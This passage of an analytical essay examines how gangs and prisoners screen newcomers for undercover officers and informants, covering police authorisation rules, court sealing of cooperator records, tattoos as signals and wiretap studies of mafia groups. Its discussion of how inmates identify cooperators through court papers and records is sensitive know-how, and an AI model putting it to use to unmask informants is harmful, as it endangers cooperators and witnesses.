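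| What the agent would do | Who can approve it |
|---|---|
| Minor offences, purchases of stolen goods, controlled drug deliveries, some bribes, up to five money-laundering transactions worth $1 million in total | The head of the field office |
| Most other felonies | An assistant director at headquarters, after a committee has reviewed the case |
| Crimes with a significant risk of violence or injury | The director, the deputy director or a designated executive assistant director, after the same review |
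| Taking part in violence, except in self-defence | Nobody |

An agent may thus be present when other people turn violent if senior officials accepted the risk beforehand, but he may not join in. If he learns that his targets are planning a violent crime, he must try to discourage them. A gang therefore learns much more about whether a newcomer is an agent by watching him beat somebody than by watching him buy stolen goods.

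The list of felonies that an FBI field office can approve without headquarters has also grown. Money laundering was not on the list in the Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Guidelines on FBI Undercover Operations* (1992), so laundering money for somebody must have been a slightly better test of a newcomer then than it was ten years later.

These limits are weaker than they look, because the guidelines are for internal use and give nobody a right that a court would enforce. They also cover only a small part of American policing. Joh compares about 12,000 FBI officers with more than 770,000 in state and local forces. Joh also cites a 1994 survey of 89 police departments, all of which ran undercover operations but only 62 of which had written guidelines for them. Most of those guidelines covered things like checking out equipment and filling in forms, not when to authorise an operation.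 A gang that relied on the FBI's rules could badly misjudge a city detective.

Informants come under a separate Department of Justice policy, whose gravest category of crime includes offences that involve violence by people other than the informant. Handlers have less control over informants than over their own officers, and compliance is imperfect. Lovelace reported in The Washington Times that a 2018 internal FBI audit found 82 "compliance errors" in 466 open cases in which informants had permission to break the law. Some of these may have been paperwork errors, and they do not mean that 82 informants committed forbidden crimes. But an informant willing to exceed his permission will pass tests of commitment that he would fail if he followed the rules.

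Joh notes that isolation and stress lead some undercover officers to commit crimes unrelated to the investigation, and that some come to believe in their own false identities. An officer who goes that far would pass almost any test of commitment. The gang would also gain compromising information about him, because his superiors have not authorised the crime and may prosecute him for it.

### Whether to publish a list of forbidden crimes

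Countries differ in how openly they state what an infiltrator may do. Joh reports that Italian law treats crimes by undercover officers as illegal by default but exempts particular ones, such as taking part in drug purchases. Canada changed its law after its Supreme Court held in 1999 that police who had offered to sell hashish to suspects were not clearly immune from prosecution. Since 2001 the Canadian Criminal Code, which gangs can read, has allowed police to commit otherwise illegal acts that are reasonable and proportional, but not to cause death or bodily harm, violate anybody's sexual integrity or wilfully obstruct justice.

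The British government chose not to publish such a list. The *Covert Human Intelligence Sources (Criminal Conduct) Act 2021*, which became law on 1 March 2021, created a formal procedure for authorising crimes by covert sources, who may be undercover officers or members of the public. Scott's *Authorising Crime* traces the Act to reviews of events during the conflict in Northern Ireland, which had revealed that no legal framework covered informants' crimes, and to later litigation. According to the UK Government's *Covert Human Intelligence Sources (Criminal Conduct) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2020), an authorisation must be necessary, proportionate and specific, and it makes the conduct it covers "lawful for all purposes".

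CAJ (2020), a human rights group in Belfast, and other organisations complained in joint evidence to Parliament that the bill, unlike American and Canadian rules, did not expressly rule out any crime, not even murder, torture, kidnapping or sexual offences. In *Legislative Scrutiny* (2020), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for a ban on authorising serious offences, modelled on the statute governing Canada's security service.

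In a factsheet on the bill, the UK Government argued against listing permitted or prohibited crimes because criminals, terrorists and hostile states could use the list as a "checklist" to test people they suspected. In its formal reply to the committee, the UK Government (2021) insisted that the bill did not let sources commit whatever crimes they liked. The Act passed without a list.

The checklist argument is sound, but it is much stronger for some crimes than for others. Criminals can work out without a statute that the police are very unlikely to let an officer commit murder. If Pistone's informants were right, the New York families went back to requiring a killing after one bad experience, and they had no official list of prohibitions to go by. The government itself points out that the Human Rights Act, which anyone can read, requires public authorities to respect the right to life and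 the ban on torture. A ban on authorising murder and torture would therefore reveal very little.

Secrecy helps the police more with mid-range crimes, such as arson or serious assault, where a criminal can't be sure what an officer might have permission to do. But innocent people get hurt in these crimes, and CAJ fears that the state could allow its agents to take part in them. CAJ also said that the government did not believe the Human Rights Act applied to abuses by its agents. If that is right, the safeguard that makes a list unnecessary is weaker than the factsheet implies.

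Canada also requires police departments to publish annual reports on how often officers use the law and for what kinds of acts, without details of investigations. Joh recommends regular public reporting for the United States. This should help gangs less than a list of prohibitions would, because a gang that knows how many offences officers committed last year still wouldn't know which ones they would refuse to commit.

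### What wider permission does to a test

A crime is a much weaker test of newcomers when the law lets undercover police commit it, just as the good test in the earlier example became almost useless once agents were prepared for it. Even a small chance of authorisation matters, because the gang can't tell whether a particular newcomer has it.

If the police are given permission to commit one more kind of crime, a gang that still wants to test people has to demand something worse. The permission could therefore push gangs towards more serious crimes, often against people who have nothing to do with the gang or the police. Nobody seems to have measured how large this effect is. The change that Pistone reported fits it only loosely, because the families were reacting to an infiltrator they had not tested severely enough, not to a new police power.

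Harsher tests also have drawbacks for gangs, which lose genuine recruits who refuse and attract more police attention with a serious assault than with a stolen car. At some point a gang does better to stop testing strangers and work only with people its members have known for years. If wider permission has that result, the police gain access to careless gangs but lose access to those that stop admitting strangers, and no one gets hurt in a test. Whether gangs more often respond with harsher tests or by excluding strangers probably depends on how much violence they use in their ordinary business.

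### Recruits with a reputation

Some gangs can skip tests because they already know what a recruit has done. *Street Gang Recruitment* (Densley, 2012) applies signalling theory to fieldwork with London gangs to examine why only some people with similar backgrounds and motives get into gangs. Densley argues that gangs look for costly signals because informants, rivals and thrill-seekers all have reasons to imitate genuine recruits.

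According to The Society Pages, a sociology site that summarised the study, Densley found that London gangs particularly valued an established reputation for violence that was effective but "disciplined". A recruit who can use violence when it is useful and then stop is more valuable to a gang than one who attacks people at random, because random attacks bring the police and start fights the gang doesn't want. The finding contradicted the popular view, after the 2011 riots, that London gangs were chaotic and irrational.

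An established reputation is hard for an undercover officer to acquire, because he would have to build it over years among people who talk to each other, by doing things he is mostly forbidden to do. Screening by reputation suits a neighbourhood gang better than a smuggling network, because the gang's members can ask around. Campana's point that information about reputation spreads poorly in the underworld applies less to a few streets where everybody went to the same schools.

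*'We'll show you gang'* (Densley and Stevens, 2014), a companion article on how young people in London's gangs choose their actions, drew on interviews with 69 self-described members and associates, a large sample for a study of people who have good reasons not to talk. Some may have exaggerated their involvement, or how selective their gangs were, since people like to think that they got in on merit. Interviews with members also cannot show how many recruits with the right reputation failed to get in, or how many got in without one because a cousin spoke for them.

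A survey that includes people outside gangs can partly fill this gap. In *Selection into Street Gangs*, Pyrooz and Densley (2016) built a scale of such signals from a national American survey that followed young people over time, whether or not they joined a gang. Researchers can use such data to test whether people who send the right signals are more likely to join, but they can't easily tell whether gangs turned the others away or the others never wanted to join.

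### The evidence a test leaves behind

A violent test also gives the gang compromising information it can hold over the recruit. Campana, writing for the RCMP, treats this leverage as a by-product, since gangs use violence mainly for other purposes. But a gang can also create it deliberately, as when a Camorra boss ordered his men to carry out killings together.

Screening and binding protect a gang against different people. Requiring a killing screens out undercover officers, who cannot commit one. It does not screen out a cheat, who may be willing to kill, or a man who will turn informant the next time he faces a long sentence. The evidence of the killing binds these men. A member who wants to make a deal with prosecutors has to explain a murder, and one who runs off with the money leaves behind people who know about the murder.

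It is hard to tell how much of the mafia's silence comes from members holding incriminating evidence about each other. Pistone said that members very rarely agreed to cooperate with the government, but he attributed this to an upbringing that taught them helping the authorities was shameful. Fear of a murder charge would also keep them quiet, and one infiltrator's testimony isn't enough to separate the two effects. The families apparently managed without the killing requirement for some time, which suggests that they did not think such evidence essential, or that most members had given each other enough of it by other means.

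Prosecutors can weaken the hold by offering a member leniency for the crimes he admits, and Campana recommends plea bargaining for this purpose. Authorising a crime in advance removes the hold completely. Suppose a gang films a recruit burning down a shop on its orders. The film could send an ordinary criminal to prison for years, but it is useless against an informant if a British agency authorised the arson, because the authorisation made it lawful. The gang still believes it can ruin him, so it is likely to trust him with more than if it had never tested him.

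## Prison records and tattoos in surveys, court files and field studies

Gambetta treats time in prison as a credential because other criminals can check it. If a man claims to have spent five years in a particular prison, a court must have convicted him on a certain date, and hundreds of people who were in that prison at the same time could say whether they remember him. Other criminals had no similar way to check Donnie Brasco's invented career as a jewel thief.

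The state certifies a prison record to a high standard of proof and at its own expense. The police can enter a false conviction in a database, but they can't so easily invent cellmates who remember the man. To have real ones, an officer would have to live in prison himself, and almost no investigation would justify five years inside. A real criminal makes no extra sacrifice, because he would have served the time anyway. Time served is therefore a better signal than a year of unpaid work as a lookout, which is a burden for a genuine recruit too.

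A prison record proves that a man committed a crime, but it reveals much less about his other qualities. It also shows that he got caught, so a forger with four convictions is certainly a forger but perhaps not a good one. Nor does a record prove loyalty, since many informants have one too. Other criminals therefore also want to know whether he was released early, and why.

### How a sentence can reveal an informant

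In American federal courts, a "cooperator" is a defendant who helps prosecutors convict other people, usually in return for a shorter sentence. The federal judge Hornby (2019) explains in *Can Federal Sentencing Remain Transparent?* why this reward is hard to hide. Many federal crimes carry a minimum sentence, and a judge can generally go below it only if the prosecutor files a motion stating that the defendant gave "substantial assistance" against others. A defendant whose sentence is below the minimum therefore looks like an informant to anyone who knows the law.

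A prisoner sentenced below the mandatory minimum may have an innocent explanation if his crime involved drugs. A rule known as the safety valve lets some drug defendants avoid the minimum by telling prosecutors all they know about their own offence and closely related ones, whether or not the information is useful. A suspicious cellmate may still distrust someone who used it. In the 2017 fiscal year, 6,198 drug cases qualified for the safety valve, nearly as many as the 7,128 defendants for whom prosecutors sought a reduction for cooperation.

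Those 7,128 people were 10.8% of federal defendants sentenced that year, but the share was 34.8% in the eastern district of Pennsylvania, which includes Philadelphia, and 2.6% in the western district of Washington. A prisoner who knew only which district a newcomer's case came from could estimate the chance that he had cooperated at about one in three for the first district and about one in 40 for the second. These figures leave out reductions that judges grant after sentencing, which added about 1.5 percentage points to the national share in 2010.

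Court papers matter so much because few cases go to trial. An accomplice who testifies at a trial faces the man he accuses. But 97% of people convicted of serious federal crimes now plead guilty, so most of the evidence about who helped the prosecution is in plea agreements, sentencing memoranda and transcripts.

### Asking a newcomer for his papers

A Bureau of Prisons working group found that in many federal prisons, other inmates ask a new arrival for "his papers" (quoted in Hornby from the minutes of a 2017 committee meeting). If he says he doesn't have them, they tell him to get them, so he asks his relatives or writes to the court. A Bureau intelligence officer testified in a Texas case in 2015 that prisoners also often have friends and family look up other inmates on Google, LexisNexis or PACER, the federal courts' online records system.

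The demand for papers works even though nobody has to comply. A man whose papers show that he did not cooperate with the authorities will gladly produce them to clear himself. The men who make excuses will then mostly be those with something to hide, so other prisoners can treat an excuse as an admission. This screening takes almost no effort, because prisoners only have to ask and draw conclusions from the answer.

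Outsiders face similar checks. When the sociologist Trammell interviewed people about violence among inmates, she called them "informants", the usual research term, and one asked whether she was a police officer. Another was willing to continue because a woman he knew, Judy, had vouched for her and he had found her details on her university's website, which she could not easily have forged.

In 2001 the Bureau of Prisons reported that inmates were pressing each other for copies of two documents, the presentence report and the judge's statement of reasons. The courts stopped making the statement of reasons public, and in 2002 the Bureau forbade prisoners to keep either document in their cells. But the courts then put criminal case files online, after a pilot project in 11 courts found no evidence of harm from remote access. The pilot could measure only the uses people had already thought of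 for the files. By 2006 a website called whosarat.com was using files from the system to expose people. Tunheim and Cassell (2006), in *Website Posting Information on Criminal Case Cooperation*, warned their fellow judges that the site identified undercover officers as well as suspected cooperators.

### What the Federal Judicial Center survey found

The best count of harm to people identified in this way comes from the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. Its *Survey of Harm to Cooperators* (Williams, Stienstra and Astrada 2016) covered federal judges, prosecutors' offices, federal defenders, representatives of court-appointed defence lawyers, and the chiefs of probation and pretrial services offices. They reported at least 571 instances of harm or threats to defendants and witnesses over the previous three years. Threats of physical harm to cooperators or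 their friends and family were the most common. Defendants were most at risk in custody, while witnesses were usually in pretrial detention or free when they were harmed or threatened.

Respondents often said that court documents or proceedings had identified the cooperator. This fits the working group's account of inmates demanding papers in many prisons, and one judge's report, quoted in The Marshall Project's *Is the Internet Endangering Criminal Informants?* (2016), that somebody had put up flyers about a cooperator in his own neighbourhood.

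The respondents were all officials or lawyers, not prisoners, and knew only about cases that reached them. The survey therefore missed anyone who was beaten and told nobody, and some incidents may have been counted twice because two offices in the same district reported them. Respondents also had to guess how attackers knew that a victim had cooperated. An attacker might have heard it from a co-defendant and asked for the papers only to confirm it, or falsely claimed to have seen them. Prosecutors and defence lawyers both benefit from stronger protection for cooperators, so they may be readier to blame documents that a court could seal than gossip.

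If prosecutors sought sentence reductions for about 7,000 cooperators a year, as they did in 2017, then as a rough estimate, 571 instances over three years is fewer than three for every hundred cooperators. The true rate could be several times higher because the survey reported a minimum. The figure also includes witnesses who were not defendants. Still, the comparison suggests that most cooperators either go undetected or are found out by people who do nothing about it. Fear of harm seems to affect more people than harm itself, and respondents said it had affected both defendants' and witnesses' willingness to cooperate.

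### Making every file look the same

Sealing a cooperator's documents does not protect him if other defendants' documents remain open, because the seal then identifies him. In June 2016 a committee of the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, therefore recommended that judges create a sealed supplement in every case, so that its presence would not reveal who had cooperated.

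Suppose 100 men arrive in a prison from eastern Pennsylvania, and 35 of them have cooperated. If cooperators' court papers look different from everyone else's, the other 65 can use theirs to prove that they kept quiet. If all the papers look alike, the 65 lose that proof, and other prisoners can tell only that each man has a 35% chance of being a cooperator. A prisoner who attacked one of the 100 at random would pick a man who had not cooperated about two times in three.

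The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri takes several steps to keep its records from revealing who cooperated. Its *Procedures Regarding Cooperator Information*, last updated in March 2026, require a private conference at the judge's bench in every felony plea and sentencing. The judge reads the same statement before each one. Court reporters leave the start and stop times out of the transcript, presumably because a long conference would suggest that there was something to discuss. When an inmate asks for his docket sheet, the list of filings in his case, it comes with a header stating that the public cannot tell from the entries whether he cooperated. The header gives him an official explanation to show anyone who asks.

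Several courts also bar prisoners from possessing the revealing document. A 2012 order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, *Disclosure of Sealed Documents in Criminal Cases*, lets defendants read their sealed supplements only in the presence of a judge, lawyer, probation officer or warden. This protects the defendant, because other prisoners gain nothing by threatening a man who can't get the document. Schelling made the same point about bargaining, where a person can benefit from being unable to give way.

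Other federal judges resisted uniform secrecy. The committee that drafts the rules of criminal procedure compared five possible changes, according to papers published by U.S. Courts, but the rules committees rejected the request to change the rules. In a report finished in 2018, a task force proposed putting plea and sentencing documents in separate electronic folders that lawyers could open remotely but that other people would generally have to visit a courthouse to read. It also proposed that the Bureau of Prisons treat more court documents as contraband and discipline inmates who force others to produce them.

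Hornby opposes hiding the reasons for a sentence. He argues that victims should know why a judge was lenient, that defence lawyers need to know in order to ask for equal treatment, and that the Bureau of Prisons is responsible for violence in its own prisons. He also doubts that secrecy would work. Prisoners can infer cooperation from repeated delays in sentencing, a reduced charge, or what co-defendants know, and they reportedly learn quickly what skipped numbers on a docket mean. This last objection is the most damaging to the policy, but Hornby overlooks the value of making prisoners less sure, since someone who would attack a proven informant may hesitate to attack a man whose sentencing was merely delayed.

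The courts have since moved in different directions. In September 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, where cooperation had been so common, issued *Procedures Regarding Guilty Pleas and Sentencing*. The court had long sealed documents that mentioned cooperation, but the unsealed plea agreements varied so much that inmates could still work out who had helped. Every plea agreement and government sentencing memorandum now has a sealed supplement, and inmates are not allowed to have copies. In July 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama ended automatic sealing, which had probably hidden too much from the public, according to its *General Order Impacts the Filing of Plea Negotiation and Sentencing Documents* (2026). Anyone who wants a document sealed there must now ask. If mainly cooperators ask, the request may suggest that a defendant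 cooperated.

The Daily Record's *More records on cooperating witnesses would be sealed in MD* (2026) reports that Maryland's federal judges proposed in August 2026 to extend their use of sealed supplements to sentencing memoranda and to forbid any mention of cooperation in the unsealed documents. The judges are taking comments until 19 October and expect the order to take effect around 7 December.

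Uniform sealing also creates a set of supplements that together list every cooperator in a district, which may attract thieves more than any single file would. In the summer of 2025 hackers broke into the federal courts' filing system. Polantz and Graef's *Federal courts go old school to paper filings* (2025) describes how courts then went back to paper for sealed documents, which lawyers in southern Florida had to deliver in plain envelopes. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland allowed electronic filing again that September, but its *Procedures for Filing Sealed Documents* (2025) made sealed documents impossible to view electronically. Like the gangs in Baccara and Bar-Isaac's model, courts must choose between sharing information conveniently and limiting what one breach can reveal.

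### Fighting when nobody knows your record

Other prisoners can also learn from court papers what a newcomer did, which for some purposes matters more than whether he informed. A man with a known history of violence can expect others to leave him alone. If prisoners without such a history fight to acquire one, as Gambetta argues, fights should be more common where inmates know less about each other. The sealing orders should have little effect on these fights, since they hide cooperation but leave the conviction public.

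Gambetta's strongest evidence is the finding that women become at least as violent as men once in prison. A blog post, *Which are more violent* (2010), quotes the passage, in which he cites a large study of Texas prisons by Tischler and Marquart and adds that imprisoned women still rarely kill anyone. This exception fits his theory, because a prisoner who wants to show she can defend herself needs to win a fight, or at least take part in one, and a killing would bring a much longer sentence for little extra reputation.

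Another explanation is that guards may write up women for scuffles they would overlook among men, which would inflate the women's figures in studies based on disciplinary records. Surveys of prisoners avoid this problem. The same post cites one from the journal Criminal Justice and Behavior, in which between 129 and 346 of every 1,000 inmates reported violence by other inmates, depending on the prison. Differences that large suggest that prison conditions matter as well as the kind of people held there, but they don't show that the important condition is how well inmates know each other.

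Research on prison gangs gives some support to Gambetta's argument. Skarbek's *The Puzzle of Global Prison Order* (2016) compares prisons in Brazil and Bolivia, which officials govern badly, with prisons in Scandinavia, which officials govern well and where inmates do little to organise themselves. He argues that shunning troublemakers keeps order only in small communities where prisoners know one another's reputations. In *Prison Gangs, Norms, and Organizations* (2012), he uses evidence from California to argue that informal rules break down as prisons become larger and more crowded and as fewer arrivals have been in prison before. Inmates then form gangs, which protect their members and later prey on others.

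Skarbek and Gambetta agree that trouble follows when prisoners know too little about one another, but their predictions differ somewhat. Gangs could replace individual fights, because a man whose group will avenge him doesn't need to prove that he is dangerous. Crowding could also cause fights for simpler reasons, such as a shortage of beds and telephones. Skarbek chose cases that cover a range of conditions, which helps explain how order arises but can't separate these causes. A better test would follow men transferred between prisons and compare those whose reputations were known in the new prison with those whose reputations weren't.

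### Tattoos as a burned bridge

A criminal can show a tattoo to people who have no access to his file. Tattoos on the face, neck or hands are the most useful signals because many employers will not hire someone who has them. Suppose a visible gang tattoo reduces what one man could earn lawfully from 30 to 10, and what another man, with a long record and no qualifications, could earn from 12 to 8. If membership is worth 15 more to each of them than his lawful job, only the second will accept the tattoo. The gang gets the recruit with fewer alternatives, who is also less likely to leave.

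A tattoo also discourages its wearer from leaving or informing. Lawful life would be worth only 10 to the first man once he had the tattoo, so he would have less reason to desert. An informant with a well-known mark on his face would find it hard to start again under a new name. But a tattoo is a weaker bond than compromising information, because the wearer takes the loss when he gets the tattoo, not when he cheats, and a tattooed robber could still run off with the money and keep it.

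Tattoos become a weaker signal as they grow fashionable and employers mind them less. Laser removal also weakens the signal, since a man who can pay to have a tattoo removed gives up less by getting it. An undercover officer may also pass with a convincing temporary tattoo if nobody looks too closely or for too long.

### Soviet thieves and unearned marks

Most criminal tattoos are not on the face, and many require little sacrifice. They work like badges of rank, so somebody has to stop people from wearing ones they haven't earned. The best-known example is the tattoos of the *vory v zakone*, or "thieves-in-law", a criminal fraternity that developed in the Soviet prison camps. Danzig Baldaev, a prison guard in Leningrad, spent decades drawing inmates' tattoos, and his drawings were later published as the *Russian Criminal Tattoo Encyclopaedia*. The number of domes on a tattooed church could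 stand for the number of sentences served, and stars on the knees meant the wearer knelt to nobody.

According to the commentary published with these drawings, prisoners could challenge a man to justify his tattoos. If he couldn't justify one, he might have to remove it with glass or a piece of brick, or others might beat or kill him. Such severe punishment makes sense because the tattoos were easy to copy. For example, if a man gains 10 from a false star and has a one in five chance of exposure, only a penalty above 50 would deter him. The chance of exposure was probably high in the camps, because prisoners moved between them and brought news of who had done what.

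Prisoners also tattooed others by force, for example to mark someone they despised. Unlike a badge of rank, such a mark is believable because nobody would choose to wear it. Prisoners in the next camp could learn from it how others had judged the victim, and he could not leave it behind as he could a bad reputation.

A collector like Baldaev drew the tattoos he found striking and relied on prisoners to explain them. His drawings are good evidence that an elaborate code existed, but they can't show how many men followed it or how many wore unearned stars for years without trouble.

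The tattoo code declined along with the fraternity that enforced it. In *The Vory* (2018), the historian Mark Galeotti describes how some men in the years around the Soviet collapse bought the title of thief-in-law instead of earning it, and how modern Russian criminals often avoid the old tattoos. Tattoos that identify a gangster as a convict make it harder for him to pass as a businessman. Few people have a reason to punish an impostor once rich men can buy the rank and its holders prefer to hide it.

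### When the police learn to read the marks

Tattoos that identify a man to other criminals can also identify him to the police. Soviet police collected photographs of convicts' tattoos to help recognise suspects. In 2003 El Salvador passed an anti-gang law that treated tattoos as a sign of membership. The country's Supreme Court struck the law down the next year, but police continued to stop and arrest people with gang tattoos. The two main gangs, MS-13 and Barrio 18, responded by letting new members go without visible tattoos, and in many places they discouraged such tattoos.

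When police arrest people for having a gang tattoo, they make the tattoo riskier for real members but not for undercover officers, whose colleagues would release them. The risk can become so great that genuine recruits refuse the tattoo. The gang and the police then both lose a way to recognise members, because the people who still have the tattoos are increasingly those who joined long ago, including many who have left. Police can still easily find a former member with "MS" on his forehead, but they can't tell a new recruit from other teenagers by his appearance.

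### Studies of tattooed prisoners

*Prison Tattoos as a Reflection of the Criminal Lifestyle* (Lozano, Morgan and colleagues, 2011) tested whether tattoos distinguish more committed criminals. It compared inmates who had prison-themed tattoos with inmates who had other tattoos or none, and with college students. The inmates with prison tattoos had broken more prison rules, thought more like habitual criminals according to a questionnaire, and scored higher on risk of reoffending. Tattoos in general were much less informative.

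The result fits the signalling theory, but it has at least two other explanations. Men who have spent longer in prison have had more time both to get prison tattoos and to break rules. Staff who see the tattoos may also watch those men more closely. Tattoos could also predict reoffending without giving other criminals any new information, and the study did not test whether criminals rely on them to choose partners, as the theory claims.

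*Inked into Crime?* (Jennings, Fox and Farrington, 2014) addresses part of this problem with data from a study that followed 411 London males from the age of eight. Tattooed men committed more crime, but most of the difference disappeared when the researchers compared them with untattooed men who had had similar childhoods and personalities. The researchers concluded that tattoos are mainly a symptom of things that also lead to crime. Tattoos can still be signals, since a signal of type only has to go along with the type, not cause it. But a tattoo adds little information for anyone who already knows a man's history. The study also covered ordinary tattoos, not marks of rank that a gang policed.

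### Crowns, roses and Tren de Aragua

In March 2025 the US government used the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law from 1798, to deport more than 100 Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador without hearings. It accused them of belonging to Tren de Aragua, a gang that began in a Venezuelan prison. Lawyers and relatives of several men said officials had relied on the men's tattoos. Andry Hernández Romero, a make-up artist, had crowns tattooed on his wrists beside the words "Mom" and "Dad". Jerce Reyes Barrios, a footballer, had a tattoo of a crown above a ball, which his lawyer said imitated the Real Madrid badge.

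A government checklist that emerged in court that month awarded points for different kinds of evidence, and eight points were normally enough to classify a man as a member. A tattoo that officials linked to the gang counted for four, as did clothing or insignia linked to it. Officials were supposed to consult a supervisor and a lawyer if all the points came from symbols and associations. The government said it had not relied on tattoos alone.

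Researchers and journalists who study Tren de Aragua, including the Venezuelan reporter Ronna Rísquez, say the gang has no membership tattoo. If they are right, crowns, roses and trains do not signal membership. The gang neither requires these tattoos nor punishes outsiders for having them, so a gangster and a football fan can have the same crown.

As with a gang's test of newcomers, how much a tattoo should change an official's estimate depends on how much more common it is among members than among other men. Suppose 1% of the Venezuelan men whom officials question are members, and 40% of members and 30% of other men have one of the listed designs. A man with such a tattoo then has about a 1.3% chance of being a member. If the gang did have its own mark, which 60% of members wore and only one outsider in a thousand dared to copy, the chance would be about 86%. Officials who had learned to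 read MS-13's tattoos may have assumed that this gang also had a mark that outsiders rarely copied.

Adding up points makes the error worse when the clues go together for innocent reasons. A young man who likes basketball may have both a basketball tattoo and a Chicago Bulls shirt, and giving each four points counts one taste as two independent pieces of evidence. The officials also had less reason than a gang to correct their mistakes. A gang that misreads a tattoo may admit an informant and lose members to prison, whereas the officials' mistakes harmed the deported men, who spent about four months in the Salvadoran prison before a prisoner exchange in July 2025 sent them to Venezuela.

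## Wiretap studies of shared knowledge of violence

Court papers and tattoos mainly help criminals judge a partner's type, while compromising information is supposed to affect how he behaves. To test this, a researcher has to find out what criminals know about each other and then observe how they behave. Police wiretaps record some of both. People who don't know that the police are listening also have less reason to embellish their stories than retired mafiosi who are selling books.

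*Cooperation in criminal organizations* (Campana and Varese, 2013), the best-known study of this kind, examines whether criminals cooperate more with partners who share information with them about violent acts, and whether such sharing matters more than family ties.

### Two groups and their telephone calls

One of the groups Campana and Varese studied was a clan of the Camorra, the mafia of the Naples area, with branches in Scotland and the Netherlands. The other was a Russian mafia group that moved from Moscow to Rome in the mid-1990s. Italian police tapped the phones of both groups' key members for several months, and the researchers got permission to use the transcripts police had prepared for prosecutors. These contained 1,370 contacts among the clan's 51 core members and 295 among the 22 in the Russian group. Both totals average only a little over one contact per possible pair, so many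 pairs probably never spoke on a tapped line.

Campana and Varese recorded who was in touch with whom and how often. They sorted the conversations into four tasks, which Campana lists in his article for the RCMP as managing the group, acquiring resources, providing protection and investing in legal or illegal businesses. They also noted which members had shared information about violence and which were relatives.

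In Campana's account, relatives also serve as hostages. A gang that employs the boss's cousin knows where the cousin's family lives and can punish them if he cheats. Campana's example is Tommaso Buscetta, a Sicilian mafioso who later testified for the state. During a mafia war in the early 1980s, eight of his relatives were murdered, including two sons and a brother, although they had no role in the mafia. More were killed after he defected. On this view, a blood tie and a shared secret about a murder both deter cheating, and the question is which deters it better.

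### Testing ties that depend on each other

The data fit into grids with a row and a column for each member. One grid shows the number of contacts between each pair, another which pairs had shared information about violence, and another which pairs were related. A regression can then estimate how much more often two men were in touch if they had shared such information, holding kinship constant.

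An ordinary regression would wrongly treat the 1,275 possible pairs among the clan's 51 members as independent evidence. A single talkative member raises the figures for all 50 of his pairs. If he also happens to know about many killings, he alone can create an apparent link between talking and knowing about them. *Strength of Social Tie Predicts Cooperative Investment in a Human Social Network*, a study of cooperation among friends, avoids standard tests for this reason.

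Campana and Varese used the multivariate quadratic assignment procedure. It shuffles the names on one of the grids, moving each person's row and column together so that the grid's structure stays intact. A man who knew about many killings still knows about many, but he is now matched with somebody else's telephone calls. A computer repeats the shuffle thousands of times and recalculates the effect each time. If only 10 of 5,000 shuffles give an effect as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation for it.

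Simple shuffling is flawed when two explanations overlap. Relatives are more likely than strangers to know about each other's crimes, and shuffling the grid of violence also destroys this link between kinship and knowledge. According to *Constructing, conducting and interpreting animal social network analysis*, a guide for biologists, the best method is to shuffle only what remains after a regression has accounted for the other variables.

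All of this protects against mistaking luck for a pattern. It can't show what caused the pattern.

### A stronger link than kinship

Members of both groups who had shared information about violence were in touch more often. Kinship also mattered, but less, even in the Camorra clan, which was built around a family. Shared information about violence was also linked to more contact in work that required no violence, such as finding clean bank accounts, and in money laundering in new territories, where violence would have done harm. This rules out the explanation that these men were in touch more often simply because they had to arrange attacks together.

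Campana and Varese conclude that criminals use other ways of securing cooperation when these are available. The political scientist Henry Farrell quotes their argument at length in Washington Monthly, including a comparison with modern companies, which tend to hire on merit instead of family connections.

The comparison with kinship is less certain than the link with violence itself, because family ties were measured differently in the two groups. In the Russian group, a member counted as kin if he was related to any other member. In the Camorra clan, only a blood tie to the boss counted. Two brothers-in-law who were not related to the boss would therefore not have counted as kin, and such a crude measure tends to understate the importance of kinship.

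### The firing squad

The clan's boss also ordered that when his men committed a murder, they all had to shoot at the same time and each fire at least one shot. Campana and Varese argue that this made each man a hostage to all the others and so reduced his incentive to cheat or inform.

Suppose five men go to a killing and only one shoots. The other four can denounce him as the killer, but he can say only that they were there. They may also be guilty in law, but they have a better story to tell a prosecutor. If all five shoot, nobody has that story, and each man can denounce the other four as killers. The number of possible accusations of shooting rises from 4, all against one man, to 20, spread evenly among the five.

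The order was probably better at securing silence than at securing honest dealing, because a member who reported the killing to punish a thieving partner would incriminate himself. It also made the clan more fragile, since any of the five could get the rest convicted by talking.

The hostage explanation fits best, though it is an interpretation of one boss's motives. He may have wanted several shooters to make the victim's death more likely, or to expose undercover officers, who could not have obeyed. But the first motive doesn't explain why he insisted that every man shoot, and the second doesn't explain why he would keep asking this of men he already knew well.

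### Do secrets build trust, or does trust loosen tongues?

The causation behind the statistical result may run the other way, from trust to shared secrets. Men who already trust each other both talk about murders and do business together, and they are unlikely to tell a new acquaintance about a killing just to test him. If so, the shared secret results from a good partnership and may add nothing to it.

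The problem also arises mechanically, because both the number of contacts and the information about violence came from intercepted calls, and people who talk more will sooner or later mention more things. Suppose any call has a 5% chance of touching on violence, whoever is speaking. A pair who speak once then have a 5% chance of being recorded as sharing such information, and a pair who speak 40 times have an 87% chance. The data would show a strong link between shared information about violence and contact even if that information had no effect on anybody. Whether two people are related doesn't depend on how often they call, so this would also bias the comparison with kinship in favor of violence.

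It also isn't clear how well phone calls measure cooperation in crime. A man might call a partner every day because he doesn't trust him to do the job, and partners who meet every evening may rarely need to call. Nor does every conversation about violence create a bond, since two members who discuss a killing by a third learn nothing they could use against each other.

Finally, the police decided which calls researchers could study. *Do all the pieces matter?* (Berlusconi 2012) describes how. Criminals use several telephones, and the police may miss some of them. Officers transcribe conversations that seem relevant to crime and discard personal ones. Arrest warrants include only some of the transcribed calls, and judgments include fewer still, which is why Campana and Varese themselves advise against using judgments for statistics. Detectives investigating murders will listen most closely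 to men who talk about murder, so those men will appear to be in touch more than others. Relatives will appear to be in touch less if the police discard family calls.

I think the study shows that shared knowledge of violence and close cooperation occurred together in these two groups, but it provides much weaker evidence that the shared knowledge led to the cooperation.

### What would separate the explanations

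Dates would help distinguish these explanations. If compromising information binds people, cooperation should increase after two men learn of each other's crimes. If the mechanical explanation is right, there should be no jump at that point. But dates alone can't rule out trust as the cause, because a man who has come to trust a partner might confide in him and go into business with him soon after.

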